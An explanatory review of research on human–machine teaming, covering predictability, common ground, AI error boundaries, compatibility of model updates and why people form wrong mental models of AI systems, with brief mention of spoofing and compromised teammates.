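# Predictability and Known Limits of Human and Machine Teammates, Including Under Sabotage

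## What teammates must know about each other to work safely together

In human–machine teaming, people and machines depend on each other to get work done. A flight crew shares the flying of an airliner with an autopilot, and a ship's officers navigate with the help of a computer. The people have to predict, at least roughly, what the machine will do next and when it will make mistakes. The machine's designers have to make similar guesses about the people. Much of the research on what teammates need to know about each other came out of aviation and borrowed its vocabulary from Herbert Clark's studies of conversation. It now also covers robots and AI systems. Computer security research adds the case of a teammate that someone has turned against the team.

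An operator might supervise an unmanned ground vehicle from some kilometres away, using a screen that shows a map, a marker for the vehicle's reported position, and the picture from a forward camera. The operator sets waypoints and the vehicle drives itself between them. If, halfway along a track, the marker sits on open ground while the camera shows trees close on the left, the map may be old, or the vehicle may be forty metres from its marked position. The operator can let it drive on, halt it, or steer it by hand. The right choice depends on things the screen doesn't show: how far the position usually drifts, whether trees make the drift worse, whether the marker would change colour if the satellite signal dropped out, and whether anyone nearby has a reason to send the vehicle a false signal. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey of robot security, lists attacks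 that use false satellite positions to gradually divert a robot from its route. In *Operator Suspicion and Human-Machine Team Performance* (2019), Gay, Horowitz and colleagues put 32 air-force officers in charge of a simulated ground vehicle under cyber-attack.

### Joint activity and its requirements

The operator and the vehicle take part in what Clark called joint activity, in which what each party does depends on what the other does, as in a musical duet. *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player"* (Klein, Woods, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2004) applied the idea to automation and named four requirements. The parties need a basic compact, the ability to predict each other, the ability to direct each other, and common ground. *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004), a longer chapter by much the same group, develops these requirements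 through cases.

The basic compact is the agreement, usually tacit, to work together. Each party commits to relax some short-term aims for the joint work, to repair misunderstandings, and to give notice before dropping out. Klein and colleagues illustrate it with two drivers leaving a party. Bob doesn't know the way home. Alice does, and she agrees to let him follow her, so she slows down and gives up a short cut with many turns. Suppose instead that a go-between arranged the convoy and Bob isn't sure Alice agreed to it. After a few side streets, he decides she is lost and turns off, and she circles back to look for him. The duty to give notice matters most for safety. A driver rushing someone to hospital can switch on the hazard lights, and other drivers then stop counting on the usual rules. The equivalent for the ground vehicle is a plain warning on the operator's screen that the vehicle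 has lost its satellite fix and the marker now shows an estimate.

Interpredictability is the ability of each party to predict the others' actions well enough to plan its own. The operator needs a fair idea of how long the vehicle takes to cross a stream and how hard the crossing is for it, as well as what it will do next. Shared routines help a great deal because each party can then learn something from what the other doesn't do. If the vehicle always stops at obstacles above a certain height, the operator can infer that the track is clear when it keeps moving, though this inference can't be relied on if the obstacle sensor has failed. Both papers point out that making a machine more adaptable may also make it less predictable, so an operator who has learned how the vehicle behaves may not welcome an update that adapts its behavior to the operator.

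Common ground is the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that the parties share and know that they share. Some of it precedes the task, such as training and what each has heard about the other. Some comes from what has happened so far in the task, and some from the visible state of the work. It constantly erodes because the parties see different data and interpret the same data differently, so Klein and colleagues treat it as something people never finish repairing. They repeatedly found a failure in which one party wrongly believes that another knows something. The other party doesn't realize he should know it, so he doesn't ask, and the first party takes the lack of a question as confirmation.

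In one of their cases, researchers gave an airline crew in a flight simulator a leak from a wing tank. Such leaks are rare, so the crew suspected the fuel gauge. The captain reasoned, correctly, that a real leak would lighten one wing and make the aircraft handle poorly. He asked the first officer, who was flying, whether he was having any trouble. The first officer honestly answered no. The aircraft was handling poorly, but he was managing to hold it level and assumed that the others already knew about the leak. The crew needed another ten minutes to establish that they were losing fuel, because the captain's question was too vague to draw out what the first officer knew.

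Directability is one party's ability to change what another is doing when conditions or priorities change. A vehicle's halt button gives its operator some directability. A finer control, such as an order to ignore the satellite position and steer by landmarks, gives more, and helps when the operator doubts only one part of the vehicle.

Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to Make Automated Systems Team Players*, reduced the design problem to two properties, directability and observability. By observability they meant that people can see what the machine is doing and what it will do next. They also thought that blaming accidents on "human error" was backwards, since many of these systems perform adequately only because people make up for machines that communicate too little. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, a method for building robots that work with people,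 treated predictability as a separate property alongside observability and directability. The separation is useful because an operator may have a perfect live view of the motors and wheels and still not know which way the vehicle will go at the fork. Johnson and colleagues added that designers should provide as much of each property as the dependencies between the parties require, rather than maximise any of them, because too much information can be as big a problem as too little.

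Klein and colleagues thought that no automation then in existence or on the horizon could fully enter into a compact. At best, it might someday take part as a young child does, literal-minded and poor at anticipating. Ben Shneiderman objects that the word "teammate" misleads users about what they are getting, and prefers terms such as "supertools". The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) responds to him that armed forces already work with animals, and that calling a group a team does not make its members equal in ability or authority.

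People who call a machine a teammate tend to expect it to report problems, as a human colleague usually does. For safety, that expectation matters more than the label. A machine gives a warning only if someone built the warning in, and a person who forgets this will assume that silence means nothing is wrong.

### How a wrong picture does damage

A mental model is a person's working picture of how a teammate or system behaves and when it fails. A teammate's operating envelope is the set of stated conditions under which it should perform as described, and the range of behaviour to expect within them. Calibrated reliance means relying on the teammate only in the cases where it is good enough. This depends on the person's mental model matching the real error boundary, the line between the cases the system gets right and those it gets wrong. The National Academies committee judged that human–AI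 teams will not outperform people or AI systems working alone unless the people can, among other things, understand and predict the AI system and control it in time. This is expert opinion rather than a measured result.

Suppose that the ground vehicle's reported position is accurate to two metres in the open but can be off by fifty metres under dense trees. An operator who doesn't know this trusts the position marker in the forest and makes the vehicle turn in the wrong place. Another operator has seen the marker fail in the forest and now distrusts it everywhere. She takes manual control in open country, where the marker is accurate, and steers by a narrow camera view into a ditch that the vehicle would have avoided. Telling both operators to trust the vehicle more, or less, would help one and hurt the other, so both need to know that the position is less accurate under dense trees.

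People with a wrong picture of a teammate also notice problems later, because they look for trouble where they expect it. Klein and colleagues report a simulator study by Sarter and Woods in which pilots had programmed a descent with several altitude limits and then received a change of runway. When a pilot entered the new runway, the flight computer deleted the altitude limits, which still applied. The only sign was that two indications vanished from the display. The pilots expected the computer to retain the limits, as a human co-pilot would have. Of the 18 pilots, 4 never noticed or understood what had happened, 12 noticed too late to recover before the aircraft broke the limits, and 2 caught the problem in time. The study was small and covered only one cockpit design, but the pilots were experienced and the job was familiar to them.

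Some machines compensate for a problem so well that their teammates can learn of it too late. If ice builds up on one wing, an autopilot can hold the aircraft level without any outward sign of trouble until it can no longer compensate. The crew then takes over late and unprepared, and the aircraft lurches during the handover. People tend to give more warning. According to the National Academies' *Machine and Network Elements of Team Decision Making* (2014), human performance usually declines gradually, while overloaded automation breaks down suddenly, often without warning. Someone who watches a machine for the signs a tired colleague would show may therefore never see them. Threshold alarms are the usual remedy, but they help only partly. *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player"* notes that a rigid threshold usually trips either too early, which makes the alarm a nuisance, or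 too late.

To intervene safely, an operator must know how the machine fails, not only that something is wrong. The operator who finally takes control has the least time to find out which part has failed. If the vehicle's position estimate is off by forty metres, an order to return to the track will send it forty metres wide. If the position estimate was right but the map was old, the operator may switch off the one sensor that was working.

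### The machine's picture of the person

Machines also need to understand their human teammates. Three of the ten challenges in the 2004 paper concern a machine's ability to model its human partners, predict them and read their signals. Johnson and colleagues likewise apply their triad to both parties. Observability includes the ability to interpret the other party's signals, predictability includes taking the other's actions into account when planning, and directability includes accepting direction. They treat the human as a full actor in the system, with internal processes that the designer has to consider, and add that the design questions are symmetric even though the capabilities are not.

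Most machines have no explicit model of anyone and rely instead on their designers' assumptions about people, which can be wrong in the same ways as a model. An earlier robot-control scheme by Fong, which Johnson and colleagues extend, relies on one such assumption. When the robot's own perception is not enough, it sends the operator a question, such as whether the shapes ahead are rocks or whether it can drive through. If no answer arrives in time, the robot decides for itself. That rule is reasonable when the operator is busy and content to leave the matter to the robot. But the robot also applies it when the operator never saw the question, has collapsed at the desk, or is cut off by an adversary jamming the radio link, and in those cases it is a poor rule.

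The deleted altitude limits can be understood the same way. It is sensible for software to clear old entries when a new one arrives, as long as the pilot knows to enter the limits again. The designers' assumptions about the pilot and the pilots' assumptions about the computer were both wrong, and each error kept the other from being noticed.

Researchers disagree about how much machines can improve at reading people. Charles Billings and David Woods argue that people and machines differ so much in their ability to coordinate that mixed teams will always be difficult to design, and they doubt the value of machines that monitor a person's state and adjust to it. Other researchers try to narrow the gap, for instance by inferring an operator's mental state from physiological signals. Until such methods work, people will still have to know what the machine's designers assumed about them.

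### Four sources of unexpected behaviour

All of this assumes the vehicle has limits that someone could in principle learn. But the misplaced marker need not come from a limit, and can have any of four sources.

- **Known limit.** The manual warns that the position drifts under trees, and the vehicle is under trees. The operator forgot, or never read the page.
- **Unknown limit.** The vehicle has a weakness that nobody has found yet. Say the position slips whenever it reverses down a steep slope. It is working exactly as its makers built it.
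- **Fault.** This is a departure from expected behaviour that nobody intended, such as a loose cable or an overheating chip.
- **Tampering.** Someone has deliberately changed a teammate, its inputs or its instructions so that it acts against the team. A false satellite signal would do it, or an altered map.

Whether a limit counts as "known" depends on who knows about it. If the engineers documented a drift but the operator never heard of it, it is still an unknown limit for the operator.

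Two ships show how alike the sources can look. On June 10, 1995, the passenger ship Royal Majesty ran aground near Nantucket with 1,509 people aboard, about 17 miles from where her watch officers thought she was. Nobody was hurt, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997). The satellite receiver's antenna cable had come apart about 52 minutes after the ship left Bermuda, according to an NTSB letter with its safety recommendations. The receiver then switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from heading and speed. The autopilot was not programmed to detect the change, so it stopped correcting for wind and current, and the ship slowly drifted off course. The grounding resulted from a fault in the cable combined with a limit that had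 been in the equipment all along, the autopilot's inability to detect the switch.

Thirty years later, in May 2025, the container ship MSC Antonia ran aground in the Red Sea. Again a false position seems to have led the ship there, but this time the suspected cause was tampering. Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing* cites the tracking firm Pole Star Global, which found evidence of counterfeit satellite signals. The shipping news site gCaptain reported that, the day before the grounding, a British maritime security office had received several accounts of hours-long interference in the area. The ship's owner had not publicly confirmed the cause when the Inside GNSS article was published. Even with satellite imagery and several outside analysts working on the case, spoofing was still only a "likely" cause.

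The operator of the ground vehicle has only a camera and a minute or two, but the right response depends on the cause of the position error. If the cause is a known limit, the operator works around it, perhaps by slowing down and steering by landmarks. If the limit was unknown, the operator stops the vehicle and the team corrects everyone's mental model. If a sensor is faulty, the operator stops using it and can usually still trust the others. After tampering, the other sensors may be unreliable too, because whoever falsified the position may also have falsified the cross-checks, and may be watching how the operator responds. *DASH* (2025), a proposed defence for mixed teams, covers ground vehicles, AI agents and human analysts that may be compromised, meaning that they now serve an adversary, knowingly or not. Depending on which teammate is compromised, the team reinstalls the vehicle's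 software, retrains the AI model or replaces the analyst.

The marker looks the same in all four cases. The crew with the leaking tank reasonably started with the most common explanation for an odd reading, a faulty gauge, because gauges fail more often than tanks. That reasoning works well unless someone is causing the odd readings on purpose. An adversary who knows that this operator expects the position to drift under trees will wait to interfere until the vehicle is under trees.

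## How knowing a machine's errors changes the decision to rely on it

Knowing that the ground vehicle's reported position drifts under trees changes which of its outputs the operator acts on, even though the vehicle itself is no more accurate.

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, formalised the problem for a simple team in which a machine recommends and a person decides. In one example, a doctor's software predicts which patients will be readmitted within 30 days of discharge. The doctor uses the predictions to choose patients for a costly follow-up programme.

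### The error boundary and the person's model of it

The team handles cases one at a time. For each case x, such as a patient's record, the machine recommends an action h(x). The person accepts or overrides the recommendation, then receives a reward that depends on whether the action was right and on what the decision required of her, such as time.

The error boundary is a function f(x, h(x)) that is true when the software's recommendation h(x) is correct for case x and false when it isn't. It differs from the software's decision boundary, which separates the patients the software predicts will return from those it predicts won't. Software with a very simple decision boundary can still be wrong about a scattered and confusing set of patients.

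The person's mental model is another function, m(x′), which is true for the cases where she trusts the machine. The input is x′ rather than x because she and the machine may see different features of the same case. For example, a doctor may know that a patient doesn't take his pills, which his record omits, while the software has the latest trends in his test results. If m matched f everywhere, she would accept every correct recommendation and no others. Where they differ, she either accepts a wrong recommendation or overrides a right one.

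Bansal and colleagues single out two properties of the boundary, and one of the task, that affect how easily a person can learn it.

Parsimony is how simple the error boundary is to describe. The description is a logical formula for the failing cases, built from literals that each pair a feature with a value. If software fails only on young patients with low blood pressure, the formula is one conjunction of two literals. If it also fails on old patients with high blood pressure, the formula needs a second conjunction and is less parsimonious.

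Stochasticity is the degree to which the machine's errors depart from the formula. Software that fails on every young patient with low blood pressure, and on no one else, has a non-stochastic boundary. If it gets a tenth of those young patients right, the boundary is more stochastic. Some of this randomness may come from chance in the outcome itself, and some from training, which often accepts errors on a few unusual cases to keep the model simple. Errors can also seem random because the person can't see what causes them. If a position error depends entirely on tree cover, it will look random to an operator whose map doesn't show trees, even if the pattern is clear to the engineers.

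Task dimensionality is the number of features that describe each case. More features leave more possible formulas for the person to rule out.

### What foresight is worth

In the experiments for *Beyond Accuracy*, a worker earned 4 cents for accepting a right answer, lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, and got nothing for overriding. If p is the chance that the answer is right, accepting is worth on average

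4p − 16(1 − p) = 20p − 16 cents.

This is positive only when p is above 0.8, because accepting one wrong answer cancels the gains from accepting four right ones. A worker should therefore accept only answers that she expects to be right more than 80% of the time.

If a machine is right in 80% of cases and the worker can't tell which ones, she earns nothing on average, whether she accepts everything or overrides everything. Suppose instead she knows that the machine fails on every small circle and on nothing else, and small circles make up a fifth of the objects. She overrides the small circles and accepts the rest, earning 4 cents in 80% of rounds, or an average of 3.2 cents a round. A worker who accepted everything would need a machine that was 96% accurate to earn as much.

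A wrong mental model can be worse than none. If she wrongly believes that the machine fails on large squares, which also make up a fifth of the objects, she overrides its correct answers on those and accepts its wrong answers on small circles. She then accepts right answers in 60% of rounds and wrong ones in 20%, and loses an average of 0.8 cents a round, so she would do better to ignore the machine.

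A worker gains much less from knowing where the machine tends to err when errors fall on both sides of the boundary. Suppose the machine is wrong on 85% of the objects that fit the formula and on 15% of those that don't. Accepting its answer on an object that doesn't fit now earns her an average of 1 cent instead of 4, because 85% accuracy is only just above the 80% threshold. Accepting its answer on one that fits loses an average of 13 cents, so she should still override those. The advantage of knowing the error pattern is also hard to discover from experience. Even if she makes the best choice every time, she has about a one in six chance of having lost money after her first 20 acceptances.

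The table compares several error patterns for a machine that is right 80% of the time overall. The values follow from the payoffs and assume the worker knows the formula, where there is one.

| Pattern of errors | Share of objects that fit the formula | Value per round |
|---|---|---|
| No visible pattern | none | 0 cents |
| Wrong on all objects inside, none outside | 20% | 3.2 cents |
| Wrong on 85% inside, none outside | 24% | 3.1 cents |
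| Wrong on 70% inside, none outside | 29% | 2.9 cents |
| Wrong on 85% inside, 15% outside | 7% | 0.9 cents |

Once the worker knows where the machine tends to fail, random errors there do little harm. They do a lot of harm elsewhere, because they make the answers she would otherwise accept less reliable.

Knowing when a machine will err matters most when a single error loses far more than a success gains. If a wrong acceptance cost only 4 cents, accepting everything from the machine that is right 80% of the time would earn 2.4 cents a round, and perfect knowledge of its errors would add only 0.8 cents.

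### How people learn the boundary

The workers in the experiments had to find the boundary themselves. In an assembly-line game, an AI system named Marvin labelled each passing object as defective or not. A worker could accept the label or press a "compute" button that always gave the right answer but earned nothing. The game generated the true labels at random, so workers couldn't learn to spot defects and could score well only by learning when Marvin failed. Bansal and colleagues hired 25 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk for each condition, at an average of 20 dollars an hour, and dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to remove people who weren't really trying.

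On average, the workers did learn, but one worker's log shows how uneven the process can be. The machine, Marvin, failed on small circles. After losing money on a small red circle, the worker learned to override Marvin on small red circles, then for a while on red circles in general. She made several mistakes on small blue circles before she began to override Marvin on those too. After one last mistake on a small red circle, she played perfectly. Most of her mistakes came in the first 45 of 100 rounds.

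Her mental model of Marvin's failures was too narrow at some times and too broad at others. She lost 16 cents each time she missed an object that Marvin got wrong, but only the 4 cents she could have earned each time she overrode Marvin on an object it got right. Under these payoffs, a new user does well to start with too broad a picture of the machine's failures and narrow it later.

Scores fell when the formula had two conjunctions instead of one, and they generally fell as the number of visible features rose from two to seven. Bansal's doctoral dissertation, *Three Maxims for Developing Human-Centered AI for Decision Making* (2021), includes the study. Its charts count only the last 50 rounds, so these differences remained after the workers had had time to learn.

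Adding literals to a single conjunction, by contrast, raised scores. "Small red circles" takes longer to state than "small circles", but it describes a more specific failure, so a worker who never works out the rule may encounter it less often. The advice to build machines with simple error boundaries therefore needs some care, because a short description can cover a very large set of failures.

When errors fell only inside the formula, the share of workers making the best choice rose over the game, but randomness still made workers wary. Fewer than half trusted Marvin when it was wrong on only 70% of the objects inside the formula, even though it was right more often than in the non-stochastic condition. When Marvin made errors on both sides of the formula, at rates of 15% and 85%, the share making the best choice stayed near 50% throughout, about the same as tossing a coin. A worker who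 knew the formula could have correctly predicted whether Marvin would be right for 85% of the objects.

Dropping the lowest quarter of workers left only about 19 per condition, and probably removed some who tried honestly but never found the pattern. The averages may therefore make the boundaries look easier to learn than they are.

The factory game differs from real work in four ways. Its workers have no expertise, so they can't recognise an absurd recommendation, as a doctor sometimts can. Workers who reject a recommendation can use the compute button, which is never wrong, but a doctor who overrides the software may be. The game gives feedback after every choice, whereas a hospital waits 30 days to learn whether a patient comes back, and if the follow-up programme keeps him well, nobody finds out whether the prediction was right. A worker must also accept or reject the whole answer, while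 a doctor can let it change her opinion slightly.

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, question whether findings about such yes-or-no advice carry over to generative AI tools. They showed 577 people ten attempts by a tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. The participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success. Average bids were 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. Bids did not differ significantly between people who saw the tool fail on the simplest diagrams and those who saw it fail on the most complex. Anthis and colleagues suggest that both patterns were about equally easy to notice. That would fit the factory results, where people coped with arbitrary failures as long as they could find the rule, but the experiment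 didn't vary how hard the rule was to find.

Some people use the machine's stated confidence as a stand-in for its error boundary. In other experiments that Bansal reports, participants judged reviews or answered law-school admission questions with an AI system that displayed a confidence score. Of the 90 participants who mentioned using the score, 27% had a fixed cut-off below which they tended to distrust the system. Most cut-offs were between 80% and 100%, though some were as low as 65%. A cut-off is a very simple model of the machine's errors because it uses only one feature, but it gives no protection against errors that the machine makes with high confidence.

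### When an update moves the boundary

What a person has learned about a machine's error boundary may no longer hold after the machine is updated. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019), the companion study, begins with the example of a doctor who has used 95%-accurate software for a year and has found that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a version that is 98% accurate but errs on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know about the new errors, so she takes the wrong action for some of those patients.

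The factory payoffs show how much an update like this can cost. Suppose Marvin is right 80% of the time and fails only on blue squares, and a worker who knows this earns 3.2 cents a round. An update raises its accuracy to 85%, but the remaining errors all fall on objects where she has learned to accept its answers. She keeps overriding it on blue squares, which it now gets right. In every hundred rounds she accepts 65 right answers and 15 wrong ones, so her earnings drop to 0.2 cents a round. Once she learns the new error boundary perfectly, she will earn 3.4 cents, only 0.2 more than before the update. Each round she works from the old boundary loses her 3 cents, which takes 15 rounds to earn back, so with frequent updates she might never catch up.

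The researchers tested this in the factory game and also described the results in a shorter workshop paper, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019). Workers played 150 rounds, and at round 75 Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. For one group of workers, the formula for Marvin's errors stayed the same. A second group got a compatible update, after which Marvin might fail only on small blue squares instead of all blue squares. A third got an incompatible update, which introduced errors on objects that Marvin had previously labelled correctly.

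Compatible updates raised the team's score. Teams given the incompatible update scored lower than teams that kept the old, less accurate Marvin. Their scores dropped after the update, then settled as the workers relearned when Marvin made mistakes. The loss came during the transition, so its importance outside the game would depend on how quickly users relearn and how soon the next version arrives.

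Bansal and colleagues define compatibility by analogy with software that still works with older programs after an update. An update is locally compatible with a person's mental model if the new version is right in every case where she trusted the old one and it was right. It is globally compatible if the new version is right in every case that the old one got right, whoever the user is. Few updates will meet that standard in full, so they also use a compatibility score:

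C = (cases that both versions get right) ÷ (cases that the old version gets right).

A score of 1 means that the update introduced no new errors, and a score of 0 means that the new version fails in every case that the old one got right. The paper's claim that the score is also 0 if all the errors are new doesn't follow from the formula. In the blue-square example, every error is new, but the new version is still right in 65 of the 80 cases that the old one got right, so the score is 0.81.

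A high score can therefore be misleading when both versions are accurate. In the hospital example, the score would be about 0.98 even if every error of the 98% version were new. The score also weights every case equally, so it would be the same whether the new errors were spread across all patients or concentrated on the elderly patients whom the doctor has stopped checking.

To see how compatible ordinary updates are, the group trained classifiers to predict reoffending, death in hospital and loan default, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The larger training sets raised every classifier's ROC score, which measures how well it ranks likely cases above unlikely ones. But compatibility, the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also got right, ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. The lowest score came from a logistic regression that predicted hospital deaths. Its ROC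 score rose from 0.68 to 0.77, yet the new version got 60% of the old version's correct cases wrong.

Ordinary training takes no account of the previous version. It minimises a loss L, which is large when the new model gives a low probability to the correct answer. Bansal and colleagues add a penalty, which they call dissonance:

L_c = L + λD.

D equals L on the examples that the old model got right, and zero on the others. With λ = 1, an error on one of those examples counts double, and a larger λ makes the new model preserve more of the old successes. They also tried training the new model to imitate the old model's probabilities, either on all examples or only on those the old model got right. Imitation on all examples also pushes the new model to copy the old model's mistakes. The simple penalty on new errors did best on all three tasks.

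At first, raising λ improved compatibility with little loss of performance. Further gains in compatibility reduced performance more. This is to be expected, because the penalty shifts weight away from the cases the old version got wrong, and those cases are often the reason for the update.

Later researchers usually use the term "negative flip" for a case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. Their remedies include model ensembles and training that caps the rate of negative flips, according to *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026). *RAGFlip* (2026) describes another, which blends the weights of the old and new models.

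Language models have the same problem. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared successive releases of openly available models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Depending on the pair, the older model solved between 43 and 125 problems in a small programming benchmark, and the newer one failed 10 to 17 of those. The paper's rate of such flips is 1 − C. Some flips were cases where the old model had not been unsure, so a user couldn't have found them all from its uncertainty. Sheng and Lu also tested the new model's confidence and the disagreement between the two versions, but the best signal varied with the task and the update. They suggest sending risky cases back to the old version, which means keeping it in service.

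A developer can also tell users what has changed. Bansal and colleagues doubt that this will always be practical, because updates may be frequent and the changes often can't be summarised in terms a person can use. *A Moving Target in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2025) calls this difficulty "update opacity" and describes it as most acute when the user already knows the old version well and is confident in it. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites work by Zhang and colleagues in which users often kept trusting a system after an update had made it worse.

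Even a bare notice that the software has changed gives users a reason to start checking its output again. Without one, a doctor whose software begins to fail on elderly patients can't tell whether the cause is an update, a fault or a malicious change.

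## Why people form wrong pictures of a machine's limits

The workers in the factory game had never worked with Marvin and saw the result of every choice. Most people bring habits from other machines to a new one, and they see only a few of its mistakes before they have to rely on it.

### Expectations brought from other machines

Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, describe how experienced gamers responded to an unfamiliar kind of AI agent. DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded the work through a programme on explainable AI. The team built a small game inside StarCraft II, a video game in which players command armies. The player used two groups of five marines to defend a base against enemies that arrived three at a time. She could command both groups, which divided her attention, or hand one to the agent.

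The researchers had given the agents hidden failure conditions. For example, if an enemy was in the bottom left quarter of the map while the player had an odd number of marines, the agent stopped attacking and only moved its marines towards the enemy. The agents did badly in about a third of the waves, so using them helped a player only if she could predict which waves those would be.

The players had each spent 50 to 100 hours on StarCraft II and were used to commercial game AI, which developers tune to behave as expected almost all the time. After a few failures, several players called the agent "terrible" and were reluctant to use it, though it did well in most waves. Others thought of it as a person. One said it was "scared of the big enemies", and players gave elaborate accounts of the goals and tactics of an agent that merely attacked whatever was nearest. Some players understood correct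 explanations of a failure but rejected them because no human would fail in that way.

### One skill taken as a sign of others

The researchers had made a similar mistake. They had earlier trained an agent to play Amidar, an arcade game in which the player covers a board while avoiding enemies. The agent usually finished most or all of the first level, and it seemed to dodge enemies by turning into a side street just as one approached. The team's software could find no consistent reason for its moves, so the researchers changed the game by removing enemies, marking parts of the board as already visited, or moving the player to another spot. The agent's score plummeted every time, even with no enemies left to avoid. It had memorised good moves for the situations it usually met, and had no general ability to dodge.

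*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) measured how strongly people expect a machine that does well on one topic to do well on others. The researchers gave 203 online workers 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, participants guessed their own score and their partner's, who was either another person or an AI system. The researchers chose AI systems that were roughly as accurate on each topic as the human partners.

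They analysed the guesses with item response theory, which testing researchers use to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. In its simplest form, a score depends on

θ = a − d,

where a is ability and d is the difficulty of the question set. Kelly and colleagues applied the formula to guessed scores instead of real ones, and worked backwards to the ability that each participant attributed to the partner. A version with a separate ability for each topic predicted later guesses better than a version with one general ability. People therefore did notice that a partner was stronger in some topics than in others. But they expected an AI system's abilities to be much more highly correlated than another person's, although the real correlations were similar.

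Participants who never saw the true scores guessed that an AI system had beaten them by an average of 3.0 points out of 12, and that another person had beaten them by 0.8. They seem to have judged other people's performance by their own. Participants who thought they had done badly on a set of questions also lowered their guess for a human partner, but hardly changed it for an AI system. That is reasonable, since a machine may not find the same questions hard, but it left them with little basis for a guess except a general belief that AI is good at trivia. The study used a single task and took place in January 2023, and people's general beliefs about AI may well have changed since.

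### Conclusions from a few cases

People also have to guess how a machine will do on questions they have never asked it. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) call the rule people use to make these guesses the human generalization function. To measure it, they asked survey respondents how likely a language model was to answer a certain question correctly, then showed them how the model had answered a different question and asked for a new estimate. They collected 18,972 such responses, on questions from 79 kinds of test.

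For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, the answer to one didn't change people's expectations about the other. When expectations did change, the changes were consistent enough that a small language model trained on the responses could predict many of them from the wording of the questions. Wrong answers changed expectations more than right ones. A mistake on an easy question tended to make people doubt the model they were judging on hard questions, while a correct answer to an easy question had little effect on their expectations.

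These rules work well for judging people, whose skills usually build on each other. They worked less well for Llama 2, an openly available language model that Vafa and colleagues tested. It solved a problem about consumer spending and then failed at basic arithmetic. It correctly answered a question about Hume's moral philosophy but couldn't identify which of two short scenarios involved wrongdoing.

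Such gaps can make a stronger model less useful than a weaker one. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who tests the stronger model on multivariable calculus may trust it with all three subjects. If she gives it equal numbers of problems from each, it gets a third of them wrong. The weaker model makes no mistakes if she gives it only arithmetic.

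To see how well real models fit people's expectations, Vafa and colleagues scored each expectation as

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b).

Here y is 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, b is the person's estimate of the chance that the model will be right, and α is the weight on wrong answers. Each α describes a user who relies on the model only when b is at least α/(1 + α), so the factory game's 80% threshold corresponds to α = 4.

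GPT-4 fitted people's expectations best of the eight models tested when the threshold was 50%, scoring 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1. At 99%, it came last with 0.379, while Alpaca, a much weaker model, came first with 0.392. Vafa and colleagues conclude that large models can give people false confidence, because those who see them succeed expect too much of them elsewhere. But the gap at the 99% threshold is small, and the expectations in this test came from a statistical model of the survey responses rather than from people using the eight models. All eight are now several generations old. The study is better evidence for how people generalise than for which models mislead them most.

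### Why wrong pictures last

Feedback only partly corrects a wrong picture. In the trivia study, two-thirds of the participants saw the true scores after each set. They adjusted their guesses quickly over the first four to six sets, then slowly, but did not reach the right values. At the end, they still rated the more accurate AI systems about 0.6 points above equally accurate people.

The belief in a single general ability made some of the errors worse. Participants with a low-accuracy AI partner initially expected too much of it overall, but too little in mathematics and video games. After seeing its disappointing scores, they lowered their estimates by similar amounts in all four topics, which made their estimates for mathematics and video games less accurate.

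A person who gives up on a machine also stops collecting evidence about it. A StarCraft player who no longer gives the agent any marines won't see the waves it would have won.

In the StarCraft study, Druce and colleagues measured players' scores and mental models when they played alone, when they had the agent, and after they had also received explanations of its behaviour. Neither measure improved significantly until players received the explanations. They then chose better moments to use the agent, and many also learned to prevent the conditions in which it failed. A player who knew about the bottom left quarter could position her marines to draw the enemies out of it, so that the agent kept working.

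The explanations took some effort to deliver. An experimenter led each player through a tutorial, and players read the explanations aloud, reflected on what they meant, and saw contrasting examples of good and bad play by the agent. Since the explanations came last, some of the improvement may be due to practice. The researchers had also planted the failure conditions, so there was always a definite rule to find. The Amidar agent had no such rule, and Druce and colleagues concluded that its moves could not be meaningfully explained.

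### Errors that don't follow human difficulty

People tend to judge how hard a task will be for a machine by how hard they would find it themselves. This can be badly wrong for general-purpose AI models. *An Exam for Active Observers*, a visual test from July 2026, includes tasks such as counting the separate connected shapes in a picture. Three people averaged 96.1% on its 85 questions. In the reported results, GPT-5.5 scored highest of six leading models, at 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%, although it does very well on tests of reasoning and coding. Three people are a small comparison group, but sampling error is very unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

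Researchers call such an uneven pattern of strengths and weaknesses a jagged frontier. A field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that AI helped management consultants with some realistic tasks and made their work worse on others that looked similar. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), an economic analysis, argues that a tool's value depends on both its average quality and whether users can find out where it is reliable. That is hard to find out when a small change in the wording of a request can turn a right answer into a wrong one.

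Anthis and colleagues expected failures on easy diagrams to lower bids for their tool more than failures on hard ones, because easy failures are more surprising. The bids didn't show this, though easy failures did lower people's general opinion of AI's usefulness somewhat more. To explain the bids, they distinguish alignment (whether a tool's errors fall where the user expects them) from clarity (how sure the user is about where they fall). Everyone is clear about what a calculator can do, for example, even though it would be very odd for a person to be brilliant at arithmetic and unable to hold a conversation.

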